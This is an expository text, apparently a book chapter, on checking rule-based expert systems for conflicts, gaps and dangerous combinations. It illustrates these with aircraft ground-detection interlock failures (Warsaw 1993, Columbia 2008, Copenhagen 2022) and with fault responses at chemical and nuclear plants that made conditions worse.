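A program can recognise "open" and "not open" as incompatible from their form alone. Other incompatibilities depend on knowledge of the subject, so someone has to specify them as domain constraints, which are statements that certain facts must not occur together. For example, a constraint might state that a patient can't be both male and pregnant.

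### ONCOCIN's table of combinations

ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatment plans. It used production rules like MYCIN's, but without certainty factors. Each rule set one value, such as a drug's dose, in a stated context, such as a particular combination of drugs. Once a rule had set the value, ONCOCIN tried no more rules for it.

In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that checked these rules while the team was still writing them. The Rule Checking Program works as follows:

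1. It groups together the rules that set the same value in the same context.
2. It finds every condition that the rules in a group use.
3. It draws up a table of all combinations of answers to those conditions, and enters the rules that apply to each.
4. It marks the combinations where rules conflict or duplicate one another, and those where no rule applies.

One example is the dose of the drug cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. Seven rules set this dose using three conditions, each with two possible answers, so the table of all combinations has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows.

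| Blood counts allow a full dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after radiation | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 (default: 76) | no problem |
| no | yes | yes | 667 and 67 | redundant |
| yes | yes | no | default: 76 | no problem |
| no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| yes | no | yes | 82 (default: 76) | no problem |
| no | no | yes | 600 and 69 | conflict |
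| yes | no | no | default: 76 | no problem |
| no | no | no | none | missing rule |

Rule 76 doesn't conflict with Rules 80 and 82 because it is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only if no ordinary rule applies.

The conflict concerns patients whose blood counts are too low for a full dose. Rule 600 gives them their previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre, whichever is lower. Rule 69 also reduces the dose for the low counts. Since ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, the order of the two rules would decide whether the patient got Rule 69's reduction. Both gaps also affect patients with low counts. For each gap, the program prints a draft rule with the dose left blank for the oncologist to fill in.

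Suwa and colleagues report that the program suggested rules the oncologist had overlooked, though they don't say how many. The conflicts and redundancies it found generally came from a rule with the wrong context. Once, it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the team realised that several yes/no items were really alternative values of one item.

### Following chains of rules

The Rule Checking Program examines one table at a time, so it can't detect how a condition in one table depends on rules in another. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a Lockheed program that partly solves this problem. CHECK compares every rule with every other and records the results in three tables. The first two compare the rules' IF parts and THEN parts, and two rules that match in both are duplicates.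 The third shows which rules can feed others by recording where one rule's conclusion appears among another's conditions, and CHECK searches it for loops. CHECK also reports conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that lead nowhere.

CHECK's test for conflict was narrow, however. According to Preece and colleagues, it required both rules to have exactly the same conditions. Suppose the inlet of the tank lets in cold water, and the rule base contains these rules:

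- Rule 1: IF the level is above 2 metres, THEN the tank is full.
- Rule 2: IF the tank is full, THEN shut the inlet.
- Rule 3: IF the temperature is above 80 degrees, THEN the tank is overheating.
- Rule 4: IF the tank is overheating, THEN open the inlet.

Rules 2 and 4 give opposite commands, but CHECK would not report them because their conditions differ. A table like ONCOCIN's would include a row for a tank that is both full and overheating, but it couldn't show whether any sensor readings lead to that state, which depends on Rules 1 and 3.

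KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, works out a label for each conclusion, listing the smallest sets of inputs that produce it. It starts with the rules that use only inputs, then moves on to the rules that depend on those, and continues until it has covered the whole rule base. In the tank example, the label for "shut the inlet" is {level above 2 metres}, and the label for "open the inlet" is {temperature above 80 degrees}.

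KB-Reducer then merges the input sets of each pair of incompatible conclusions. Here the result is {level above 2 metres, temperature above 80 degrees}. Unless someone has declared this combination impossible, KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction and shows the engineer which readings would cause it and which chains of rules lead to it.

The method assumes that every rule fires as soon as its conditions hold, and that new facts never cancel old conclusions. It can't build labels for circular rules, so an engineer has to remove any loops first. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece reports that Boeing used a later version on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults, although the tool took a great deal of computation to run.

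COVER, from Concordia University in Montreal and Bell Canada, does the same kind of search backwards from a conclusion the user selects. Its main addition is a search for missing rules that takes chains into account. A table-based checker might report a missing rule for an intermediate conclusion that never arises, whereas COVER can use the chains to detect that no inputs lead to that conclusion.

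### Why exhaustive checking becomes impossible

Some checks stay fast as a rule base grows. Looking for a misspelt conclusion takes one pass through the rules, so twice as many rules take about twice as long. Comparing all pairs of n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 550 rules that is 150,975, which a computer can do easily.

The search for missing rules grows much faster. With p items of data that can each take v values, there are vᵖ complete situations. Preece and colleagues describe a rule base with only 144 rules but 49 data items with three values each, which gives 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, situations. A computer that checked a million per second would need more than seven billion years, and one more item would triple the time.

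COVER generated only about 11,000 combinations for this rule base because it combines only data items that rules or chains already connect. It also tries small combinations first, and when it finds one that no rule covers, it skips larger combinations that contain it. If this still takes too long, the user can limit the size of the combinations.

The second shortcut loses nothing, because a larger combination would only repeat the same gap in more detail. But the first can miss a real gap. If no rule connects a drug with the patient's kidney function, COVER won't check whether the rules cover a patient with failing kidneys who needs that drug. An author who has overlooked a danger has often written no rule connecting the facts that create it.

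Some pruning is still necessary, because most combinations are of no interest. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* argues that completeness checking isn't very useful in practice. Most possible patterns of data may never occur, and experts tend to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience. If an oncologist guesses to fill a blank in a table, the gap disappears from the report, but the new rule may be wrong.

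Tracing every chain can also take exponential time. If rules have b conditions on average and chains are d rules long, there are roughly bᵈ paths to follow. But real chains are often short. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER's full check on five systems of 105 to 550 rules. Chains in these systems averaged no more than two rules, and the check never came near its theoretical worst case, though it took hours on the largest system.

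### What turned up in finished systems

The five systems in this Concordia study diagnosed faults for NASA and Bell Canada, selected products for 3M, diagnosed neurological illness, and planned care for the British health service. Their developers had already tested them and delivered them to users, but COVER still found errors, some of them potentially serious.

One rule in the NASA system was supposed to report when the automatic attitude control of an astronaut's manoeuvring unit had failed to correct a roll. It required the control to be off and the gyro to be on, which could never happen together, so, like the lead-test alert in Boston, the rule could never fire. The condition for the control should have read "on".

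DISPLAN, the British care planner, contained a conflict that was harder to see. One rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every item on a list of home assessments to "irrelevant" for the same patients. "Going home" was on that list, so it received two values. A reader would have to look up the list to notice the problem.

Other anomalies were harmless. In the Bell Canada system, one rule listed the circuit cards to replace when four particular warning lamps were lit, and another applied when three of those lamps were lit. COVER reported that the three-lamp rule subsumed the four-lamp rule, since it also applied when all four were lit. But the four-lamp rule came first in the file and the engine used the first rule that matched, so the technician got the right advice. If someone reversed their order, the three-lamp rule would mask the other, and the technician would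 replace too few cards. The developers knew this and left the rules as they were, because the alternative was more complicated conditions.

COVER also reported a missing rule about replacing a fuse that hadn't blown. Many of the other rules it reported as missing covered situations where the right response was to do nothing. Some loops were also intentional, and in a forward-chaining engine refractoriness can stop them from running forever.

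Whether an anomaly matters therefore depends partly on the inference engine. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe say in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that only conflict is guaranteed to be a true error. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN until someone edits one and forgets the other, but in a system with certainty factors they make the system count the same evidence twice, as with the repeated signs of fever discussed earlier.

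Preece and Shinghal conclude that the checks that took the least computation were the most useful, because the anomalies those checks reported were common and usually indicated real mistakes. They acknowledge that the five systems they studied aren't a representative sample.

### Experiments with planted faults

The number of faults a tool misses in a real system is hard to measure because nobody knows how many there are. Several groups therefore tested tools on faults they had planted. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, reviews this work and explains why much of it is inconclusive.

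At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. Manual testing was highly effective, and a consistency checker did badly. But the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is impossible with a large one, and the checker only compared pairs of rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools like KB-Reducer.

Rushby and Crow at SRI International compared manual testing with a simple rule checker on a 100-rule aerospace system. They found real faults but planted none, so they didn't know how many there were in total. The rules also had a very simple, flat structure. The Concordia study used more complicated systems but didn't compare COVER with other kinds of tool. A fourth study, by the company SAIC, planted faults in two systems for the nuclear industry. People who used an improved version of COVER did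 significantly better at finding them than a control group, but the study didn't include testing tools.

Preece and colleagues then ran their own comparison on GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitors satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Different people independently created three faulty versions, with 77 faults in total, including misspellings, wrong values, deleted conditions and deleted rules. The researchers ran three tools on each version. A consistency checker looked for conflicts and redundancy, a simple completeness checker looked for data that the rules didn't use as expected, and a third tool generated test cases.

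| Method | Faults found, out of 77 | Found by this method alone | Staff time to analyse each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checker | 30 | 8 | 2 hours |
| Completeness checker | 26 | 13 | 4 hours |
| Test cases | 25 | 10 | 2 days |

Together the methods found 55 of the 77 faults (71%). They found 16 of 26 in the first version, 22 of 26 in the second and 17 of 25 in the third. Thirty-one of the 55 were found by only one method, which is a good argument for using all three. The completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, and the other methods found none.

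All three methods did badly at finding wrong numbers, catching one out of ten. If an engineer types 90 degrees instead of 80, the rules can still be consistent and complete. The tests rarely helped because they didn't deliberately try values near the limits in the rules.

The researchers had no battery experts, so they used the correct version of GIBUS to supply the expected answers. This probably made some faults easier to spot than they would be in practice. But the tests exercised at most 46% of the rules, and the researchers used only the consistency checker's simpler functions, which didn't search the full range of chains.

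More fundamentally, 71% should not be treated as a detection rate for unintended harmful inferences, because the planted faults were mistakes in particular rules. None of these experiments measured how often the tools catch harm from rules written exactly as intended. Preece later wrote, in *Building the Right System Right*, that knowledge about how well such methods work was "very restricted and sparse".

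### A dangerous rule base with no anomalies

Preece gives an example of a harmful action that a checker should look for: opening a spacecraft's airlock when it isn't certain that everyone inside is wearing a spacesuit. Suppose the airlock uses these invented rules:

- Rule 1: IF the inner door is shut, THEN the cabin is sealed.
- Rule 2: IF the inner door is open, THEN keep the outer door shut.
- Rule 3: IF the cabin is sealed AND someone requests an exit, THEN open the outer door.
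- Rule 4: IF the cabin is sealed AND nobody requests an exit, THEN keep the outer door shut.

The inner door is either open or shut, and someone either requests an exit or doesn't. In each of these four situations, the rules give exactly one command for the outer door. The rules contain no conflict, redundancy, loop or gap, and Rules 3 and 4 both use the conclusion of Rule 1, so a checker would report no problems.

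But suppose an astronaut requests an exit while a colleague without a helmet is still in the airlock, checking the astronaut's suit. The inner door is shut. Under Rule 1, this means the cabin is sealed, so Rule 3 opens the outer door and the colleague dies. Rule 3's precaution is sensible, but it protects only the people in the cabin.

As in the archive, no rule mentions the fact that matters, so an engineer first has to add a new input, "someone in the airlock has no sealed suit", and then a domain constraint:

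NOT ("open the outer door" AND "someone in the airlock has no sealed suit")

EVA, a later research tool from Lockheed, checks a constraint like this by trying to prove the forbidden combination. It works backwards from "open the outer door" to Rule 3, which needs a sealed cabin and a request, and then to Rule 1, which needs the inner door to be shut. It assumes that any input it reaches can occur. It would therefore report that the rules allow the forbidden combination when the inner door is shut, someone requests an exit, and someone has no sealed suit.

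The engineer might then add "AND everyone in the airlock has a sealed suit" to Rule 3. With that change, no rule gives a command for a request made while someone lacks a sealed suit, and an ordinary check for missing rules would find that gap. A fifth rule can keep the door shut in that case.

Someone still has to think of the constraint. Preece describes a method by the researcher Lance Miller that starts with interviews in which experts name actions that could cause harm, whether or not the system performs them correctly. Developers then test for those actions before looking for less serious faults. Listing what a system must never do may be easier than specifying the best answer in every case.

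A constraint can also hide a danger if it rules out a situation that could occur. A checker uses constraints such as "No patient is both male and pregnant" to discard impossible cases. The airlock constraint instead describes something that can happen but must not. Suppose an engineer trusts the crew's procedures and declares that nobody ever requests an exit while someone in the airlock lacks a suit. The checker will then discard the fatal case and report no problem, even though the rules would still open the door.

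## Aircraft interlocks that misjudged whether the aircraft was on the ground

After touchdown, an airliner slows with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and reduce its lift, putting more of the aircraft's weight on the wheels so that the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. An interlock keeps the spoilers and reversers shut in flight and releases them on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so designers use proxy signals. As with the airlock's checker, this depends on an assumption about which situations can occur, in this case that the signals will be right whenever the aircraft needs to stop.

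### Two possible errors

An interlock that releases too easily can be fatal, because spoilers reduce lift and an open reverser can make an aircraft hard to control. A pilots' forum thread, *Old but interesting GV incident*, describes a technician who used sticks to disable the switches that detect weight on the wheels while changing a tyre on a Gulfstream V business jet. The aircraft then flew in "ground" mode, and its spoilers came up when the pilots closed the throttles just before touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Israel Aircraft Industries Ltd. Airplanes* (2025) orders changes to another business jet's flight manual to make it less likely that the reversers will operate in the air.

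The usual proxy for being on the ground is the signal from a squat switch on the landing gear. Each main leg contains a strut, a shock absorber that shortens under load, and the switch detects the shortening. AOPA, the American pilots' association, notes that the same signal can control many other functions on turbine aircraft, such as blocking fuel dumping. Wheel speed is another proxy, since the wheels normally spin up when they touch the runway.

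Designers can require several signals to agree before the interlock releases. This makes the interlock less likely to release in flight, but more likely to hold when the aircraft is on the runway.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

In 1993 the Airbus A320 used these conditions:

Spoilers may extend: (L ∧ R) ∨ (W_L ∧ W_R)

Reversers may deploy: L ∧ R

L and R mean that the left and right main struts are compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each strut. W_L and W_R mean that the left and right wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots also had to select the spoilers and reversers, but they could not override the interlock.

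On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. An earlier crew had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, and it touched down on its right main gear first.

| Time | Event | Distance from start of runway | Both struts compressed? | Wheels on both sides above 72 knots? | Spoilers | Reversers |
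|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:33:48 | In flight | – | no | no | locked | locked |
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches | 770 m | no | no | locked | locked |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches | 1,028 m | no | no | locked | locked |
| 15:33:52 | Pilots move levers to full reverse | 1,112 m | no | no | locked | locked |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear touches | 1,525 m | yes | no | released | released |

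The two main gears touched down 9 seconds and 755 metres apart. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to a very light touchdown that didn't compress the left strut enough to register as a landing. When the interlock released, only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

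A strut switch measures load on the landing gear, so an aircraft can be on the runway without triggering it. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) calculated that when the nose gear touched at 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the runway. Compressing both struts took 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 per strut. Even a perfectly level landing would therefore have failed the test at first, and Leyman estimates that this would have delayed the spoilers and reversers by about four seconds.

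The spoilers' second condition, wheel speed, was meant as an alternative sign of landing. But the runway had about 3 millimetres of standing water, and the tyres aquaplaned, sliding over the water without spinning up properly. The two signals weren't independent, because the wings' extra lift both kept the struts extended and reduced the load on the tyres, which made aquaplaning more likely.

The extra speed protects an aircraft from a sudden loss of wind over the wings. But Leyman calculates that the interlock worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots extra, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather, while Airbus's allowed 15, which left 8. The harmful result came from combining a rule for pilots with a rule in the aircraft, so checking the software alone would not have found it.

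The wheel brakes had their own condition, although accounts of the accident often say that the same interlock disabled them. In the normal mode, the wheels on both main gears had to reach 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated, but strut compression was not required. The pilots tried to brake soon after the right gear touched down, but the brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The official report adds to the confusion because its narrative ties the brakes to 72 knots, a threshold that doesn't apply to them according to its technical description. Leyman also describes the interlock differently, giving the spoilers and reversers the same conditions. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* formally expressed the pilot manual's description of the brakes and found ambiguities and gaps in it.

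### How much each cause mattered

The official investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and listed the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The tower had reported a wind that was partly a headwind, but the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above its limit of 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing.

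Leyman built a model of the landing to estimate how much each factor added to the stopping distance. He had previous connections with Airbus, though he says he reached his results independently. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, but in his model the aircraft slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 metres, close to the recorded 2,830. These are his results for changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Distance needed to stop | Saving |
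|---|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m | – |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal at a height of 50 feet | 2,700 m | 460 m |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 m | 415 m |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 m | 250 m |
| Tailwind within the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m | 205 m |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 m | 125 m |
| Correct height on approach | 3,055 m | 105 m |
| Manual instead of automatic limits on braking | 3,145 m | 15 m |

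The savings overlap, so they can't be added together. On a runway of about 2,800 metres, only the first two changes would have been enough on their own. Leyman points out that the later A330 and A340 released their spoilers when one main gear and the nose gear touched, which at Warsaw happened six seconds before the left gear touched. He writes that this rule would have cut the distance to 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. With only the interlock changed, the aircraft would have stopped about 55 metres before the end of the runway, a margin so small that an error in the model could change the result.

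A lower speed would have helped partly by satisfying the interlock sooner. If the pilots had stayed within Lufthansa's limits for both speed and tailwind, the struts would have compressed promptly in a level landing, and Leyman estimates that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. He concludes that there is little point in singling out one cause.

Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus later added logic to reduce lift partially as soon as the aircraft touched down, but leave enough for the pilots to take off again. This seems a good approach because a partial response does less harm if the evidence of landing is wrong, and it helps the wheels take the load that the other rules require.

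### Reverse levers that gave forward thrust

At Warsaw every sensor worked, but in the next case some of the wiring had probably broken. On 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60, a small business jet, began its take-off from Columbia, South Carolina, with badly underinflated tyres. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), the first tyre burst just after the aircraft passed V1, the speed beyond which pilots should normally continue a take-off. The captain nevertheless tried to stop. She deployed the thrust reversers, and the aircraft began to slow.

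The wiring for the right squat switch ran down the landing gear between the two right tyres. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009), a letter written during the investigation, concludes that flying debris from the tyres probably damaged it. The cockpit recorder captured a warning tone indicating that the system had changed to "air" mode. This set off a sequence of rules, none of which had the purpose of accelerating an aircraft on the ground:

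| Rule, in simplified form | Why it made sense in flight | What happened at Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| IF the ground signal is missing, THEN use air mode | A faulty switch should not release the reversers | The damaged circuit put the system in air mode on the runway |
| IF the system is in air mode, THEN stow the reversers | An open reverser could make the aircraft hard to control | The reverser doors closed |
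| IF the system is in air mode and the reversers are stowed, THEN control the engines for forward thrust | The pilots need normal engine power to keep flying | The engines changed to forward thrust |
| Set engine power according to the angle of the levers | The pilots should get the amount of power they request | Levers raised for full reverse produced nearly take-off power |

The last rule was dangerous because each engine's forward and reverse levers shared one angle sensor. After the engine computers changed modes, they treated a command for strong reverse thrust as a command for strong forward thrust. To reduce the forward thrust, the pilots had to move the reverse levers back to their stowed position, the opposite of what someone trying to stop would expect.

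Learjet's engineers had another reason to stow the reversers after almost any fault. If one stayed open in flight, the pilots would have to identify the affected engine, adjust the power on the other, and shut the affected one down. Pilots in past emergencies had shut down the wrong engine. Stowing the reversers automatically removed that task, so having them stowed was a reasonable safe state for an aircraft in the air.

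Investigators reproduced the sequence on a stationary Learjet 60. With the reversers open and the engines at idle, they switched the squat-switch signal to "air". The reverser doors closed, and the engine computers changed to forward thrust over about two seconds, while the cockpit levers stayed in reverse. The reverser lights flickered briefly, then all went out. The pilots at Columbia therefore had only one indication from the reverser system, the absence of the lights they expected.

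Earlier Learjets had cables connecting the levers to the reversers. If the doors closed by themselves, the cables moved the levers and reduced engine power. The Learjet 60 was the first model to replace this connection with a fully electronic one. No regulation required the levers to move, and the new design didn't reproduce the movement. Like the order of conditions in MYCIN, the old mechanism contained a useful rule that nobody had stated separately. The Learjet 45, which met newer certification rules, electronically moved the levers back and reduced the engines to idle.

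The aircraft was about 760 metres from the end of the runway, travelling at 123 knots, when the forward thrust began. About seven seconds after the warning tone, the first officer said, "shut 'em off". At 123 knots, an aircraft covers about 440 metres in that time. The aircraft left the safety area beyond the runway at more than 100 knots, crossed a road and hit an embankment. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died.

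The NTSB named poor tyre maintenance and the captain's late decision to stop as the probable cause, and the reverser design as a contributing factor. It could not determine whether the aircraft would have stopped in time without the forward thrust, because nobody had reliable data on braking with four ruined tyres and damaged hydraulics. The evidence supports its narrower conclusion that the unwanted thrust made the aircraft leave the runway at a much higher speed.

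### The repair after Troy

Learjet had already tried to fix this problem. In January 2001, a Learjet 60 hit deer while landing at Troy, Alabama. Investigators found deer fur in the left squat switch, and engine sounds on the cockpit recording showed that power rose above the maximum for reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire, and both pilots suffered critical injuries.

In 2003 Learjet moved its instructions for an unexpected closing of the reversers into the emergency section of the flight manual. In 2005 it offered a modification that used wheel speed as a second sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The new condition was, in simplified form:

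Ground = S ∨ (W ∧ F)

The reversers can stay open if the squat switches indicate ground, or if the wheels are turning fast enough and the aircraft has recently been in air mode for at least two minutes. After a normal flight the air-mode requirement is met, so wheel speed can keep the reversers open if a deer breaks a squat switch. But in a rejected take-off the aircraft hasn't flown yet, so wheel speed has no effect and the reversers still depend entirely on the vulnerable squat-switch signal.

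The restriction fit the original aim of preventing deployment in flight, but it limited the modification to accidents like the one at Troy. The Columbia aircraft had the modification. Even without the two-minute requirement, the second signal might not have helped, because the wheel-speed wiring ran along the same landing gear legs as the squat-switch wiring, where debris could cut both.

Learjet and the FAA could have known that the problem could occur during a rejected take-off. In June 1998, two tyres failed on a Learjet 60 taking off from Washington Dulles. The damage cut the squat-switch wiring, the reversers stowed when the crew tried to stop, and the aircraft left the runway. The pilot reported this to a voluntary safety database. A table of combinations like ONCOCIN's would also have included the case of a damaged switch with no previous flight, but the table would have given a definite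 result for it, "stow the reversers", and an engineer would still have had to recognise that this was wrong.

### What regulators required later

In 2009 the NTSB recommended that the cockpit levers on new and existing Learjet 60s always match the position of the reversers. It also asked for clearer warnings and for training that covered rejected take-offs. In its final report, it argued that a pilot procedure was not an adequate substitute for a design change, especially when the correct action was counterintuitive.

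The FAA issued a directive on preventing tyre failures in 2010 and another on protecting the braking, spoiler and reverser systems from damage in 2013. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Learjet Inc. Airplanes* (2020) requires a system that monitors the reversers and, if they malfunction, gives the pilots a spoken command. The FAA estimated that the system would cost about $30,000 for each of 289 American-registered jets. Owners had 1,200 flight hours or 48 months to install it, whichever came first. Bombardier's *Installing a thrust reverser voice command warning system* gives the calendar deadline as 25 June 2024, more than 15 years after the crash. The NTSB supported the directive but asked for a shorter deadline, which the FAA refused.

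An anonymous commenter objected that a warning left the underlying fault in place. Another aircraft type had received a modification that kept its engines from accelerating above idle after a similar failure, without relying on the crew. The FAA replied that relying on pilots was appropriate in this case and that a direct spoken command would help them respond faster.

The commenter's solution seems safer than a command, because a startled pilot may instinctively do the wrong thing, though a command is certainly better than expecting pilots to notice missing lights. TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, describes an A320 with a hydraulic failure that accelerated unexpectedly while taxiing. The pilot pulled both levers to maximum reverse, probably by instinct. The left engine gave reverse thrust, but the right engine gave forward thrust because of the hydraulic failure, which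 pushed the aircraft to the left.

### When the reversers stayed open

Closing the reversers was dangerous at Columbia, but leaving them where they are when the ground signal disappears can also be dangerous. In a 2022 incident at Copenhagen, an A320's engine software prevented the reversers from stowing without weight on the wheels, according to SKYbrary's *A320, Copenhagen Denmark, 2022*. This rule fits the general aim of keeping reversers from moving in flight, but it assumes that they are already closed when the aircraft leaves the ground.

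On 8 April 2022, a TAP Air Portugal A320 bounced several times while landing. The captain had already deployed the reversers when he decided to take off again. The left main gear was in the air after a bounce when he increased the thrust, so the left reverser stayed open. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) records that the crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway. They then flew a circuit on one engine and landed.

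Holding equipment in its last position, as a computer in a process plant once did after a fault, is safe only if that position suits what happens next. At Copenhagen, the protection against this was a procedure that forbade pilots to abandon a landing after selecting reverse. Both pilots knew it, but FlightGlobal reports that they were convinced the reversers would stow when they selected take-off power. In a case study of a similar event, Airbus says that following the procedure prevents such events, but it has also developed changes to the aircraft as additional protection.

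## Fault responses that made process plants more dangerous

Many chemical plants work in batches, in which a reactor fills, reacts, cools and empties before starting again. A controller's response to a fault may be safe in one phase and dangerous in another. In one reactor, the dangerous response was to leave the controls alone, just as keeping the thrust reversers where they were was dangerous at Copenhagen.

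### Holding the controls still

IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* describes the accident without naming the company. It is an October 1981 issue of a safety newsletter from the chemical firm ICI, which IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, now publishes. In simplified form, the reactor's computer followed these rules:

- Rule 1: IF the catalyst is in the reactor, THEN increase the flow of cooling water to the reflux condenser.
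- Rule 2: IF a signal from the plant is abnormal, THEN record a fault.
- Rule 3: IF there is a fault, THEN leave all the controls as they are and sound an alarm.

A reflux condenser cools the vapour that boils off a reaction and returns it as liquid, which carries heat away.

| Event | Rule that applies | Cooling flow | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst goes in | Rule 1 | low, beginning to rise | starts to produce more heat |
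| A gearbox sensor signals low oil | Rule 2 | low | heating up |
| The computer responds to the fault | Rule 3 | stays low | heating up |
| Operators check the gearbox and find the oil level normal | none | still low | overheats; the relief valve opens and discharges the contents into the air |

A simple heat balance explains why Rule 3 is usually safe:

C × dT/dt = G − R

In the middle of a steady reaction, cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. Holding the controls at their current settings keeps the cooling rate constant, so the temperature stays constant too, and the operators have time to investigate. But just after the catalyst goes in, the reaction produces heat at an increasing rate, and cooling has to increase with it. Suppose the reaction produces 500 kilowatts of heat, cooling removes 100, and the reactor's contents need 8,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree.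 The temperature then climbs by 3 degrees a minute, or 30 degrees during a ten-minute inspection of the gearbox. In practice it would climb further, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

The oil signal was false, but a real shortage of oil would have had the same effect. Better sensors would have made the accident less likely but would not have removed the danger. Margetts suggests requiring two out of three sensors to agree before a reactor shuts down. If each sensor gives a false signal in 1% of batches, independently of the others, two or more will do so in the same batch about 0.03% of the time. But if the gearbox were really losing oil, all three would correctly detect it, and the computer would still hold the cooling at its current setting.

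According to the newsletter, blanket instructions of the form "When a fault develops, do this" are to blame, and every fault should be considered separately in every operating mode. Designers understandably avoid this. With eight phases and 20 fault signals, they would have to consider 160 combinations, while a blanket rule requires only one decision.

In March 2010, a bad connection on one valve disabled the automatic control system at a French biogas plant, according to the French Ministry of Ecology's 2014 review, *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*. The system could then neither transfer the gas nor burn it off. The plant kept producing gas, so the gas holder filled up and released 600 kilograms through its safety valve. The operator couldn't do anything from the control room and had to go out and turn the valves by hand, and one of them was stiff.

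### Shutting off what the process still needed

Switching equipment off can be dangerous if the process continues without it. On 14 July 2007, staff at a French polystyrene factory switched to the site's own generators during a thunderstorm, because brief power cuts spoiled the product. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, three generators were available at 22:20, but the storm knocked one out at 22:43 and the other two couldn't supply enough power. Three minutes later, the unit entered its safety mode, which shut off all the utilities the process depended on.

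The reaction didn't stop, and by 23:05 the pressure in the first reactor was rising. Mains power returned at 23:18, but the system didn't allow the units to restart immediately. At 23:20 a safety disc burst and sprayed out 10 tonnes of polystyrene and 3 tonnes of styrene. The operator had opened the reactor's vent too late, partly because the emergency procedure required so many other actions to put three production lines into safe mode. Running on generators protected the product, closing the utilities was meant to make the unit safe, and delaying a restart is a common precaution, but together these measures left a reacting mixture without the services it needed.

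A loss of power also triggered a harmful response at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by passing its steam through pipes in a tank of water. *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser* (2011), by the plant's operator, TEPCO, reports that the loss of direct-current power triggered an interlock that drove some of the condenser's valves towards closed. Closing these valves keeps the reactor's steam from escaping if a pipe has broken, but after the tsunami the reactor badly needed the condenser for cooling.

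It isn't clear how far the valves closed. TEPCO infers that those in one of the condenser's two circuits stayed partly open, because the water in its tank had fallen from about 80% to 65%, and TEPCO thinks steam must have boiled it away. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. Both could be right if some steam got through, but too little to matter. The operators weren't sure that evening either. At 18:18 they opened two other valves and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They suspected that the interlock had closed the valves they couldn't see, or that the tank had run dry, so they closed one of the two valves they had just opened and left it closed until 21:30.

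Some plants have a standby mode between full operation and shutdown. In February 2015, after problems with a machine called an expander, staff at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, switched a unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol to a standby mode called Safe Park. The unit had a slide valve to keep hydrocarbons and air apart. The US Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* notes that the company had classed this valve as safety-critical for normal operation, but that it couldn't keep them apart in Safe Park. Steam pressure had to hold the hydrocarbons back instead.

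ISHN's *Multiple safety deficiencies led to 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil refinery* reports that steam then leaked through the slide valve and out of an opening where people were trying to repair the expander, so a supervisor reduced the steam. Hydrocarbons then flowed backwards through the unit to an electrostatic precipitator, a device that removes dust with charged plates and produces sparks in normal use. The precipitator exploded, and debris nearly hit tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic.

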